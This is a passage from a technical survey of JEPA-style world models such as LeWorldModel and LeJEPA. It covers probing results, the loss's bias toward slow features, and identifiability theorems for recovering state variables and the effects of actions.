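Squaring a correlation gives roughly the R² used earlier. For LeWorldModel, the block's angle has an R² of about 0.81 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a non-linear one, so the latent state contains the angle, but partly in a non-linear form. Rotation in three dimensions is much harder to predict from the latent state. On Cube, a non-linear probe predicted the cube's position with a correlation of 0.999, but its horizontal rotation with a correlation of only 0.164, compared with 0.304 for DINO-WM.

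Velocity is missing for a more basic reason, which is that the encoder sees one frame at a time. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the released LeWorldModel models on all four tasks. Linear probes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but velocities no better than chance. The probes failed on velocity even when given three consecutive latent states. The single-frame limit doesn't explain this, because three positions determine a velocity. The recovered positions may be too imprecise. At an R² of 0.95, the typical error in a position is 22 per cent of its standard deviation, and an object may move less than that between frames. In the CartPole experiments by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, three frames were enough to recover velocity.

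Maes and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel detects physically impossible events. They defined surprise as the difference between the predicted and actual next latent state, and measured it on altered recordings from Two-Room, Push-T and Cube. Surprise rose significantly in all three environments when objects suddenly jumped to random places. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is limited evidence of physical understanding, because a model that always predicted almost no change would also have a large error when an object jumped across the image.

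### Too many latent dimensions

LeWorldModel does worst relative to its rivals on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. A linear probe reads the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996, so missing information cannot be the reason. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause. The only thing that varies much in Two-Room is a position, which takes two numbers to describe, but SIGReg pushes the encoder to spread its representations equally in 192 directions. The encoder can get closer to that spread only by folding and twisting the map of the rooms, which probably distorts the distances that the planner uses to compare a predicted state with the goal.

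Experiments by Achituve and colleagues support this explanation. LeWorldModel's success rate on Two-Room was 95 per cent with 32 latent dimensions and 88 per cent with 192. With a larger encoder and 384 dimensions, it was 83 per cent. Achituve and colleagues also simulated two damped oscillators, whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. A linear probe recovered these four variables with an R² of 0.980 from a model with four latent dimensions, 0.930 with six and 0.904 with eight. The theorem that guarantees LeJEPA's recovery of the true variables also assumes that the number of latent dimensions equals the number of those variables.

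A narrow latent state does not suit every task, and the best width is not known in advance. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues found that performance dropped when the state had fewer than about 184 dimensions. The adaptive version by Achituve and colleagues learns how many dimensions to use. It solved every Two-Room test episode with 8 of its 192 dimensions and reached 79 per cent on Cube with 16.

### Why slow features win

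SIGReg keeps the variance of each latent dimension near 1, so each dimension adds about 1 − R² to the prediction loss, where R² is the fraction of its variance that the transition model predicts. A dimension that records a motionless background adds nothing, one that tracks a moving ball with an R² of 0.9 adds 0.1, and one that records random flicker adds 1. The loss therefore favours features that stay the same or change slowly, whether or not they matter for a task.

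*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) showed that an encoder can achieve a perfect score on the training objective without recording any of the moving objects in a video. Suppose each video has its own background of random noise, which stays fixed until the video ends. An encoder that copies D of the noise values and ignores everything else produces the same latent state in every frame, so the prediction error is zero. The values differ from video to video and are independent of one another, so the variance and covariance penalties are zero too.

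Sobal and colleagues tested this with a million short videos of a dot whose movements followed recorded actions. When the background noise changed in every frame, linear probes could locate the dot from the JEPA models' latent states. When the noise stayed fixed within each video, the JEPA models failed this test even after tuning, whether they were trained with VICReg or contrastive negatives. Probes could still locate the dot from the latent states of a model trained by reconstruction, unless the noise was very bright.

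*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the algebra proves the degenerate encoder reaches zero loss, but not that a better encoder has a higher loss. If the dot's motion is perfectly predictable, an encoder that tracks the dot can also reach zero prediction error. In practice, a transition model makes small errors on anything that moves, so encoding the background instead gives a lower loss.

Karmann and colleagues found the same problem in LeWorldModel. They replaced the plain backgrounds of its four tasks with a wood texture that differed between episodes but never changed within one. The success rate averaged 20 per cent over the four tasks and was 4 per cent on Push-T, where Maes and colleagues had measured 96 per cent with a plain background. In Pong, LeWorldModel's latent state retained the score but not the ball or either bat, although its 192 numbers leave ample room for the game's six variables.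 DreamerV3 also failed to retain the ball in Pong, probably because of the ball's size, but the likely cause in LeWorldModel is the ball's speed. Tuning the weight of SIGReg recovered most of the missing information in Pong but helped little in the two more complex games. The training loss did not reveal the problem. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure that appears mainly in fast-changing environments, which they call physical representation laziness.

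One remedy is to train the model to infer, from two consecutive latent states, which action the agent took between them. This inverse-dynamics task preserves information about whatever the agent controls. It raised the average success rate against the wood texture from 20 to 77 per cent. In Pong, however, the latent states kept information about only the bats, since the actions do not directly move the ball or change the score. MotionJEPA, which Karmann and colleagues propose, subtracts each frame from the next and trains the latent states to predict a compressed version of the difference. This prediction task needs no record of actions. With it, the latent states kept information about the ball, the bats and the score, and the success rate against the wood texture reached 82 per cent, or 86 per cent when combined with inverse dynamics.

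Slowness and predictability do not decide everything, because features can help to predict one another. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. Its next colour is unpredictable, so keeping it in the latent state adds to the loss. But its present colour shows whether a waiting cyclist is about to move, and leaving it out makes the cyclist harder to predict. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects, among the sets S of features that fit into the latent state, one that maximises

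I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

Yₜ(S) denotes the feature values at time t, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the present values reduce uncertainty about the next ones. The objective therefore evaluates whole sets of features rather than single ones.

To test this, Levy and colleagues trained a model with only three latent numbers on pictures that combined two photographs and a light. At each step, one photograph changed and the other stayed the same. The more often the light's colour determined which photograph would change, the better probes could read the colour from the latent state, although the next colour was always random. In another test with two pairs of photographs, making one pair more predictable made the model encode the other pair less well, even though the other pair's behaviour had not changed. A feature can thus disappear from a latent state because something unrelated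 became easier to predict. These scenes are small and artificial, and the size of such effects in large models trained on natural video is unknown.

### The dispute over discarding detail

LeCun argues for latent prediction because much of what a camera records, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant. A JEPA can ignore these details, whereas a decoder has to account for them. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* likewise describes JEPA's tendency to learn abstract features as a common reason for choosing it over reconstruction.

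Some experiments support him. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent, though the results with reconstruction varied considerably between training runs. Li replaced the decoder in Dreamer with a contrastive loss. The two versions performed similarly on plain backgrounds, but when natural video played behind the robot, the contrastive version did much better on all three tasks and the original made little progress. Li's models also learned from rewards, which helps them keep the information a task needs. In an earlier test without such distractions, however, Dreamer's developers found that reconstruction worked better on most tasks.

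*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposing case. It defines a world model as a generative model that simulates the possibilities open to an agent, and holds that training one needs a "generative loss grounded in observation data". The architecture it proposes includes latent prediction, but also requires the model's predictions to be tested against the observations themselves. This matters because a pure JEPA loss compares two quantities that the model itself computes, which makes collapse possible.

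SIGReg rules out a constant encoder without using a decoder, so defenders of JEPA can cite it against the objection about complete collapse. It does not stop an encoder from losing individual features, however. In the example by Sobal and colleagues, an encoder that records only background noise satisfies both the prediction loss and the anti-collapse penalties. A reconstruction loss would penalise that encoder for every object missing from the reconstructed image.

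Reconstruction favours features that are large and bright, while latent prediction favours those that are easy to predict, so either can miss features that matter for a task. Experiments so far suggest that reconstruction works better with detailed but static backgrounds, and latent prediction can work better with complicated moving ones.

The two losses can also be combined. Levy and colleagues required their model to reconstruct a coarse version of one of four photographs. The latent state then kept more information about that photograph and about its partner, which the model never had to reconstruct, but less about the other two. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that a small loss tied to the observations can change which features a JEPA keeps without requiring it to reconstruct every pixel.

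## When prediction determines the true state variables

A model can predict perfectly with latent coordinates that mix the true state variables, as the pendulum example with the cubic mixture showed. Identifiability theorems give conditions on the environment, the data and the training loss under which every optimal model recovers the true variables, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation. Many of the known conditions involve time, because unordered observations are consistent with too many different sets of latent variables.

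### Why observations alone are not enough

For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, and the freely swinging pendulum becomes a linear system:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.05 ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − 0.5 θₜ

Suppose that a sensor records only the angle. A model could store the velocity in units ten times smaller, as v = 10ω, and adjust its equations to match:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.005 vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − 5 θₜ

Starting from an angle of 0.20 and a velocity of 1.0 (so v is 10), both systems give 0.25 and then 0.295, and they agree at every later step, so no recording of the angle can show which one is right. More generally, if the true state changes from s to As, where A is a matrix, then a model with latent state z = Ls and transition matrix LAL⁻¹ produces the same outputs for any invertible matrix L. The data do determine the frequency of the swing, because it depends only on the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the same for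 A and LAL⁻¹.

A modeller can fix the units by requiring each latent number to have a variance of 1, but the latents can still mix the true variables. For example, suppose an environment has two independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve, so that a scatter plot of its states is a round cloud. Rotating every point about the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre moves (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and returns (2, 0) to where it began. Each ring of the cloud turns as a whole, and the cloud's density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the twisted cloud has the same distribution as the original. Its two coordinates are again independent, but each now depends on both of the original variables. A decoder that reverses the twist before drawing would produce the same images in the same proportions, so unordered images give no reason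 to prefer the original variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this twist as a test case.

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the general problem of recovering independent variables that an unknown nonlinear map has mixed. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that this problem always has infinitely many solutions if the map is unrestricted. Their construction takes any two observed variables and replaces the second with its percentile among cases that share the same value of the first. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for every value of the first variable, so the new variable is independent of the first. If independence is the only test, any single pixel could therefore be mistaken for one of the true variables.

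Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about representations in which each latent number follows one true factor, such as an object's position. When there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many reversible maps leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input. Each map therefore gives a second set of factors that fits the images equally well. A method that finds one set has mixed together the factors in the other, and the images are not enough to determine which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

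Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels.

The theorem applies to methods that must work on arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. For example, if the observation map is linear, non-Gaussian variables are identifiable, while Gaussian variables can be recovered only up to a rotation, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023). Cameras are far from linear, so world models need another source of identifiability.

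### What time adds

The order of observations can reveal the twist. Suppose the state moves from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), a step of 0.1. The twist leaves the starting point at (2, 0) but rotates the end point by 378 degrees to about (2.00, 0.65), making the step more than six times as long. If the true variables change in small steps, an encoder that keeps successive latent states close together will avoid this twist. Time order alone is not enough, because a flexible transition model can compensate for any scrambling. The theorems therefore also restrict how the true variables change.

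Some identifiability results rely on non-stationarity, or changes in the environment's statistics over time. In time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, a network learns to tell which segment of a recording an observation came from. They assume that observations are a smooth, reversible function of the state variables, and that these variables are independent within each segment, with variances that change between segments in sufficiently different ways. With unlimited data, applying linear ICA to the network's features recovers a fixed function of each variable separately, such as its square.

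*Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) covers environments that share one type of dynamics but differ in hidden parameters, such as pendulums of different lengths. Earlier theorems for this case required a label for each environment. In *Meta-iLaD*, the model instead infers the parameters from a few other recordings of the same environment. The main assumptions are that the observation map is invertible and that the present state and the parameters fully determine the next state. Ye and colleagues prove that the states, the parameters and the transition function are then all identifiable.

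Temporal dependence can be enough to recover the true variables even if the statistics never change. Slow feature analysis searches for functions of the observations that vary as slowly as possible while keeping a variance of 1. Sprekeler and colleagues (2014), whose work Klindt and colleagues review, assume independent variables, an invertible observation map and no limit on the functions that the method can use. The slowest function then depends only on the slowest variable and always rises or always falls with it. The method removes everything that depends on this variable and searches for the next one. If all the variables change at different rates, it recovers each one separately. But errors build up with each step, and in practice the method handles only about six variables.

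Sparse dependencies can also help identify the true variables. In many environments each variable depends directly on only a few others. For example, a ball's next position depends on its velocity but not on the colour of the wall. Mixing the variables together would add dependencies, so Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict using as few dependencies as possible. They prove that the model recovers all the variables, up to their order and a separate reversible transformation of each. The result requires a reversible observation map, sufficiently varied transitions and a pattern of dependencies distinctive enough to single out each variable.

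### Dynamics contrastive learning

None of these results says much about an ordinary world model, in which an encoder and a transition model learn together. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, prove a theorem for this case. Their method, dynamics contrastive learning, takes its negatives from other moments in the recording. The environment follows

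sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + εₜ

where ε is random noise. The theorem has three groups of assumptions:

- The transition function f is reversible, and different states always produce different observations.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, with the same covariance matrix Σ throughout.
- The model compares latent states by squared distance, corrects for some states being more common than others, and reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

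The latent state and the learned transition model then satisfy

z = Ls + b, with L = QΣ^(−1/2)

f̂(z) = L f(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and b is a constant shift. The transition model is thus the true one in new coordinates, even if f is complicated.

The noise sets the units of the state variables, which were undetermined in the linear pendulum example. If random jolts have a typical size of 0.01 in the angle and 0.1 in the velocity, the factor Σ^(−1/2) divides the angle by 0.01 and the velocity by 0.1, so that jolts have the same typical size in every direction.

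González Laiz and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated systems with a million time steps, using a random network to turn each state into 50 observed numbers. For linear systems with three variables, the average R² was 0.99 with a linear transition model and 0.74, with wide variation, when the model predicted no change. For systems that switched between several linear laws, the scores were 0.995 and 0.77. The no-change model still reached 0.997 on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, when the time steps were short and the noise was large. A transition model seems to matter most when the regular part of the motion is large compared with the noise.

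The assumption about noise is the hardest to meet. González Laiz and colleagues write that a user must either know the form of the noise or add some. A typical simulated pendulum has no noise. Using a single camera frame also violates the assumption that different states produce different observations, but supplying several frames at once can fix this, as it did for the pendulum.

### The recovery theorem for LeJEPA

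Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved the first identifiability theorem for a JEPA, the SIGReg-based LeJEPA. Their class of environments has N variables and three properties:

- **Independence.** The variables are statistically independent, and the next value of each depends only on its own present value.
- **Stationarity.** The variables have the same distribution at every time.
- **Additive noise.** The next value of a variable is a function of its present value plus noise that does not depend on that value.

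The recovery theorem adds that every variable follows a standard Gaussian distribution and changes according to the same rule:

sₜ₊₁ = ρsₜ + √(1 − ρ²) ηₜ

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise at each step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each variable drifts back towards zero while the noise pushes it away.

The encoder outputs N numbers and, without a transition model, learns to minimise the average of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖², with the latent states constrained to a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this value only if z = Qs for some rotation or reflection Q. The latent states then change by the same rule as the true ones.

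The proof compares linear and nonlinear features. Each latent number has a variance of 1, so the squared difference between its successive values averages 2 − 2c, where c is their correlation. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising c. Any function of Gaussian variables with finite variance splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, built from the Hermite polynomials. For one variable these begin

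He₁(s) = s, He₂(s) = s² − 1, He₃(s) = s³ − 3s

One time step shrinks each part by a different factor. For the quadratic part, the expected value after the step is

E[sₜ₊₁² − 1 | sₜ] = ρ²sₜ² + (1 − ρ²) − 1

= ρ²(sₜ² − 1)

The linear part shrinks by ρ, the quadratic part by ρ², and the part of degree k by ρᵏ. Parts of different degree are uncorrelated, both at one time and across a step. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a latent number's variance that come from each degree, then

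c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and the powers of ρ decrease, so c reaches its maximum, ρ, only if the feature is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9. A feature that is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The mixed feature has a loss of 0.236 and the linear feature has a loss of 0.200, so training favours the linear feature.

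At the optimum, then, every latent number is a linear function of the true variables. Since the latent numbers also have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another, they can differ from the true variables only by a rotation or reflection. The twisted cloud satisfies the Gaussian constraint, but it is a nonlinear function of the true variables, so its loss is higher. The team checked this theorem and the ones below in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard mathematical results.

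### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Within their class of environments, if every encoder that minimises the loss (with uncorrelated latent numbers of unit variance) is linear, the true variables must be Gaussian.

The reason lies in how a variable returns to its average. An optimal encoder extracts the features that change most slowly. For a variable's own value to be the slowest feature, its expected distance from the average has to shrink by the same factor wherever it starts, so the pull towards the average must be proportional to that distance. If the noise has constant strength K and the variable has density p, the pull equals K times the slope of ln p. This gives

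K (ln p)′(s) = −λs

ln p(s) = −λs²/2K + constant

which is the formula for a bell curve. For any other distribution in the class, the slowest feature is a curved function of the variable, though it still preserves the order of the values.

The curvature can be slight. For example, if a variable s moves randomly between walls at −1 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere, its slowest feature is sin(πs/2), and a linear probe on this feature would still recover s with an R² of 0.986. In simulations by Klindt and colleagues, recovery was best for Gaussian variables. It stayed high with SIGReg over a wide range of other distributions, but fell sharply with VICReg's simpler penalties when the distributions had heavy tails.

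Linear ICA tries to separate individual variables and fails only when they are Gaussian, because the symmetry of a Gaussian distribution makes different rotations indistinguishable. This doesn't contradict the result of Klindt and colleagues, who accept an unknown rotation and use the Gaussian assumption only to rule out nonlinear distortion.

### Near misses and planning

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues bound the error that remains. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the latent numbers are from having unit variance and no correlation. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), there is a rotation or reflection Q for which

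average of ‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

For the feature that is 20 per cent quadratic, δ = 0.236 − 0.200 = 0.036 and ε = 0, so D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2 and the bound is 0.24. The actual error is 0.211. The bound weakens as successive observations become more alike, because the loss then differs little between a good encoder and a bad one. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss of 0.036 would give D = 1.8, which is larger than the variable's variance, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

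The planning theorem assumes that the encoder has recovered the state up to a rotation or reflection Q, that the planner uses the true effects of actions expressed in the latent coordinates, and that the cost stays the same under every rotation or reflection. Under these assumptions, the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the environment, with the same cost. The main example is reaching a goal state s*. A planner that minimises the squared distance to the goal's latent state, as LeWorldModel's does, also minimises the squared distance to the true goal state, because ‖Qs − Qs*‖ = ‖s − s*‖.

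*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes the condition on the cost as strong. Many ordinary goals do not meet it. For example, the cost for keeping a pendulum upright at any speed should depend only on its angle θ. If the first latent number is 0.6θ + 0.8ω, a penalty on it would apply to a mixture of angle and velocity ω, so the user would first have to find the direction of the angle in latent space. The theorem also does not establish whether a model can learn the effects of actions, which Klindt and colleagues describe as a separate problem.

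### Experiments

In their largest test, Klindt and colleagues passed Gaussian variables through a fixed nonlinear network and trained an encoder on the output. With SIGReg or VICReg, a linear probe recovered the true variables with an R² above 0.999 in every setting from 2 to 1,024 dimensions, and later runs extended this to 2,048. The same probe scored 0.73 to 0.78 when applied directly to the fixed network's output. A contrastive loss with a fixed setting for measuring similarity scored only 0.57 to 0.72 from 64 to 1,024 dimensions. The encoder's structure allowed it to invert the fixed network exactly, so the test shows that training can find the solution when the encoder can represent it, but not that an ordinary image encoder would find it.

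A harder test used images of Reacher, the two-jointed arm from the LeWorldModel experiments, with the two joint angles as the state. When the image pairs came from a Gaussian random walk with a correlation of 0.99, R² reached 0.95. Klindt and colleagues then took poses from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm, and varied the number of frames between paired images. The overall score measures how well the true angles linearly predict the latent state, and the other two scores measure how well a linear probe recovers each angle.

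| Frames apart | Overall R² | Shoulder angle | Wrist angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The overall score never exceeded 0.5. Probes still recovered both angles fairly well at a gap of 8 frames, but the latent state also varied in ways that a linear function of the angles could not explain.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they do not test its Gaussian condition separately, because the policy's data broke several assumptions at once. The wrist mostly stayed near two positions, and the two joints moved at different speeds. In 13.6 per cent of cases the shoulder had turned past half a circle, where different recorded angles can produce the same image. All the encoders were also scored on randomly sampled Gaussian poses, which favoured those trained on random walks.

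To test planning, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images and looked up the nearest real image at each point along them. The random-walk encoder gave paths about as short as those planned with the true joint angles, while the policy-trained encoder gave longer ones. The experiment involved no actions, so it tested the geometry of the latent space but not control.

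The true variables are unknown for natural photographs, so the team used human annotations instead, such as whether an object is partly hidden. LeJEPA scored highest on eight of the nine attributes with enough data, ahead of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by only 1 to 3 percentage points for every encoder, including those without SIGReg, so this small gap is not specific to LeJEPA's training method.

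### Do real environments meet the conditions?

A pendulum violates the independence assumption because its next angle depends on its present velocity, and so does any environment in which objects collide. Dynamics contrastive learning allows for such interactions. It needs a transition model because, as González Laiz and colleagues prove, a model that predicts no change cannot identify even linear dynamics. LeWorldModel has a transition model, but LeJEPA does not. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a linear or nonlinear one to LeJEPA left recovery unchanged, but they tested this only on data that followed their Gaussian rule and have not proved it.

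Klindt and colleagues give two reasons to expect Gaussian variables. First, once a variable's mean and variance are known, choosing a Gaussian distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. Second, variables that matter for tasks are often sums of many small effects, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. The wrist in Reacher is a counterexample because a goal-directed policy keeps it mostly in a few useful positions. Even a Gaussian variable may not change in the way the recovery theorem requires. For example, a rule that flips the sign of s whenever it lies between −1 and 1 leaves the distribution Gaussian, but the theorem does not cover it.

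The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.95 between frames and a fast one has 0.85. The quadratic part of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, which is still higher than the fast variable's. An encoder with two latent numbers then stores the slow variable twice, once directly and once as a quadratic, and omits the fast one. Klindt and colleagues observed this in simulation. The theorem holds roughly as long as the fast variable loses its correlation no more than twice as quickly as the slowest one. An environment with a drifting cloud and a bouncing ball would exceed that limit.

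The right number of latent dimensions is also unknown. When Klindt and colleagues made the latent state too small, the encoder kept as many dimensions of the true state as would fit and lost the rest. When they made it too large, the outcome depended on the observation map. In one environment with eight true variables, the surplus dimensions collapsed without the loss of a variable at widths up to 16, but some runs with 32 or 64 dimensions lost one. In the twisted two-variable environment, the surplus dimensions encoded nonlinear functions of the true state. Linear probes could still recover the variables, but distances between latent states no longer matched true distances, which may be what happened to LeWorldModel in the Two-Room task. In both environments, the encoder used every dimension equally until the width passed the true number, so a user could estimate that number by widening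 the latent state until the encoder stopped using every dimension equally.

Even when all the conditions hold, an unknown rotation remains, which can matter. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one latent number mixes the two positions, changing it affects both. They remove the rotation by looking at which observed variables each latent number influences. A mixture of two variables generally influences every observed variable that either one influences, so the method searches for the rotation with the fewest influences overall. They prove that this recovers each variable separately, up to order and sign, provided that no two variables influence exactly the same set of observed variables and that influences do not cancel out. The method needs no decoder or labels and works on encoders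 that are already trained.

Raw pixels may not satisfy the condition on influences. If a ball can appear anywhere in an image, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, so the theorem gives no way to separate them.

The theorems about LeJEPA all describe an optimal or near-optimal encoder with unlimited data. In a 2025 position paper, *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, Reizinger and colleagues, including Klindt and Balestriero, called for theory that also covers training dynamics, finite data and the choice of network. Experiments by Klindt and colleagues show why such theory is needed. On Reacher, about 36 per cent of runs collapsed until the team added batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. With 4,096 variables and batches of 256 examples, R² fell to between 0.65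 and 0.73, worse than a linear probe on the scrambled data. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994 with SIGReg, using the same environment and loss.

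## What actions add to passive observation

A model can recover the environment state exactly and still mispredict the effects of actions. The LeJEPA theorem of Klindt and colleagues covers recovery of the state, but a planner also has to compare actions, including ones absent from the training data.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the state s is a cart's distance from the centre of a track, and a motor pushes the cart with strength a:

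sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + 0.5aₜ

All the training data come from a controller that pushes the cart back towards the centre with a = −0.4s. In every recorded step,

sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + 0.5 × (−0.4sₜ)

= 0.7sₜ

A model that ignores the action and predicts 0.7s therefore fits the data perfectly. For s = 1 and a = 1, it predicts 0.7, while the true next state is 1.4. Supplying the recorded actions does not solve the problem, because many other models fit equally well:

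| Model | Prediction when a = −0.4s | Prediction at s = 1, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9s + 0.5a (the truth) | 0.7s | 1.4 |
| 0.7s | 0.7s | 0.7 |
| 1.1s + 1.0a | 0.7s | 2.1 |
| 0.3s − 1.0a | 0.7s | −0.7 |

In the last model the motor pushes in the wrong direction, so a planner that used it would drive the cart away from its goal. Neither more recordings of the same controller nor random disturbances to the cart would rule this model out, because the action would still follow from the state. The data need to contain different actions in the same state. From s = 1, for example, a = 0 leads to 0.9 and a = 1 leads to 1.4, and the difference gives the action's coefficient, 0.5. Control engineers have long required such variation, which they call persistent excitation, but their theory usually assumes that sensors measure the state more or less directly.

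### Recovering the state and the effects of actions together

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the LeJEPA theorem to models that receive actions. Their environment follows

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + ξₜ

where the matrices A and B describe the effects of the state and the action, and ξ is Gaussian noise. As in the earlier theorem, the state and the encoder's output both have standard Gaussian distributions. States and actions are also jointly Gaussian, and the observation map is reversible. Training minimises the JEPA prediction loss.

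Two numbers determine whether the theorem applies. The representation margin concerns the state:

R = Cov(Asₜ + Baₜ)

γ_rep = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²

R is the covariance of the predictable part of the next state. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues, λ_min and λ_max, are the shares of variance that a model can predict in the least and most predictable directions. As in the LeJEPA proof, nonlinear features are harder to predict than linear ones, and at most λ_max² of their variance is predictable. If γ_rep is positive, every direction of the true state is more predictable than any nonlinear feature, so the best encoder uses only linear features.

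The transition margin measures how much the actions still vary when the state is fixed:

ρ_tr = λ_min(average of Cov(aₜ | sₜ))

It takes the smallest eigenvalue because too little variation in even one direction of action is enough to cause problems. For example, a driver may brake at varying strengths but always steer the same way at a given position on the road. The data then show the effect of braking but not of steering.

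If both margins are positive, every encoder and transition model that together reach the lowest possible loss satisfy

z = Qs

f̂(z, a) = QAQᵀz + QBa

for some rotation or reflection Q, which Qᵀ undoes. The transition model is then correct for every action. This follows because a Gaussian policy with a positive transition margin can produce any action in any state, however rarely, and the theorem assumes a continuous transition model.

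The cart shows why the two margins are separate. If random disturbances keep the variance of its position at 1, R is 0.7² = 0.49 and γ_rep is 0.49 − 0.49² ≈ 0.25. Training can therefore recover the cart's position, up to a change of sign. But ρ_tr is zero, so the data do not determine the motor's effect.

Recorded actions can also help recover the state. Without actions, a positive γ_rep amounts to the earlier requirement that the variables change at similar speeds. Suppose a model can predict 60 per cent of one variable's variance from the past, but only 20 per cent of another's. Then γ_rep is 0.2 − 0.6² = −0.16, and the theorem does not apply. If recorded actions explain a further 30 per cent of the second variable's variance, γ_rep rises to 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the theorem applies.

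### Large errors on unfamiliar actions

Even a little variation in the actions makes ρ_tr positive, but real training stops short of the optimum, and the remaining error can be much larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose the cart's controller adds a random push e with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a = −0.4s + e. The model that ignores actions then makes an error of 0.5e, which gives an average squared error of 0.0025. If the cart's random disturbances have a variance of about 0.5, ignoring the action raises the training loss by only 0.5%. If the same model is then tested on pushes with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error from ignoring the action is 0.25, 100 times larger.

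Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove a general version. For any excess error δ on the training distribution, there is a transition model whose error is δ/ρ_tr when the actions vary by one unit in every direction around their usual values. If the policy adds exploration noise of size σ, then ρ_tr = σ², so the error grows by a factor of 1/σ². This factor is 25 for σ = 0.2 and increases without limit as σ approaches zero. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one or set an upper limit on the errors of other models.

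If encoder errors raise the loss by Δ above its minimum, the average squared distance between z and Qs is provably at most a constant times Δ/γ_rep. The bound on the transition error also grows with Δ/γ_rep and includes a term for the transition model's own error, but it holds only for actions distributed as in the training data.

To test these results, they simulated environments with two state variables and two action variables, and distorted the state with four reversible maps, such as a spiral. They trained five models per setting, each on 100,000 transitions. In the first experiment, the actions were random and the representation margin ranged from −0.26 to 0.24. The errors in the state and the transitions fell as the margin rose, without a jump at zero. So although a positive margin is sufficient for recovery, a fairly good result apparently does not require one.

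The second experiment varied σ from 0 to 1 and kept the overall spread of the actions the same. The representation margin stayed positive, between about 0.12 and 0.14, and the encoders recovered the state well. At σ = 0, the models predicted accurately on the usual actions but made large errors on a fixed set of wider-ranging actions. As in the cart example, the data determined only the combined effect of the state and the controller. Increasing σ reduced these errors, but the experiment tested only the trend, not the exact factor of 1/σ².

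The errors also affected planning. For each goal, a planner chose among 210 six-step action sequences, at least one of which could reach the goal exactly. With little variation in the training actions, it often picked sequences that ended far from where the model had predicted. With ample variation, its average error nearly disappeared. Because the encoders were accurate in every case, these failures came from the transition model. However, the environments were linear and tiny, and none of the observations were images.

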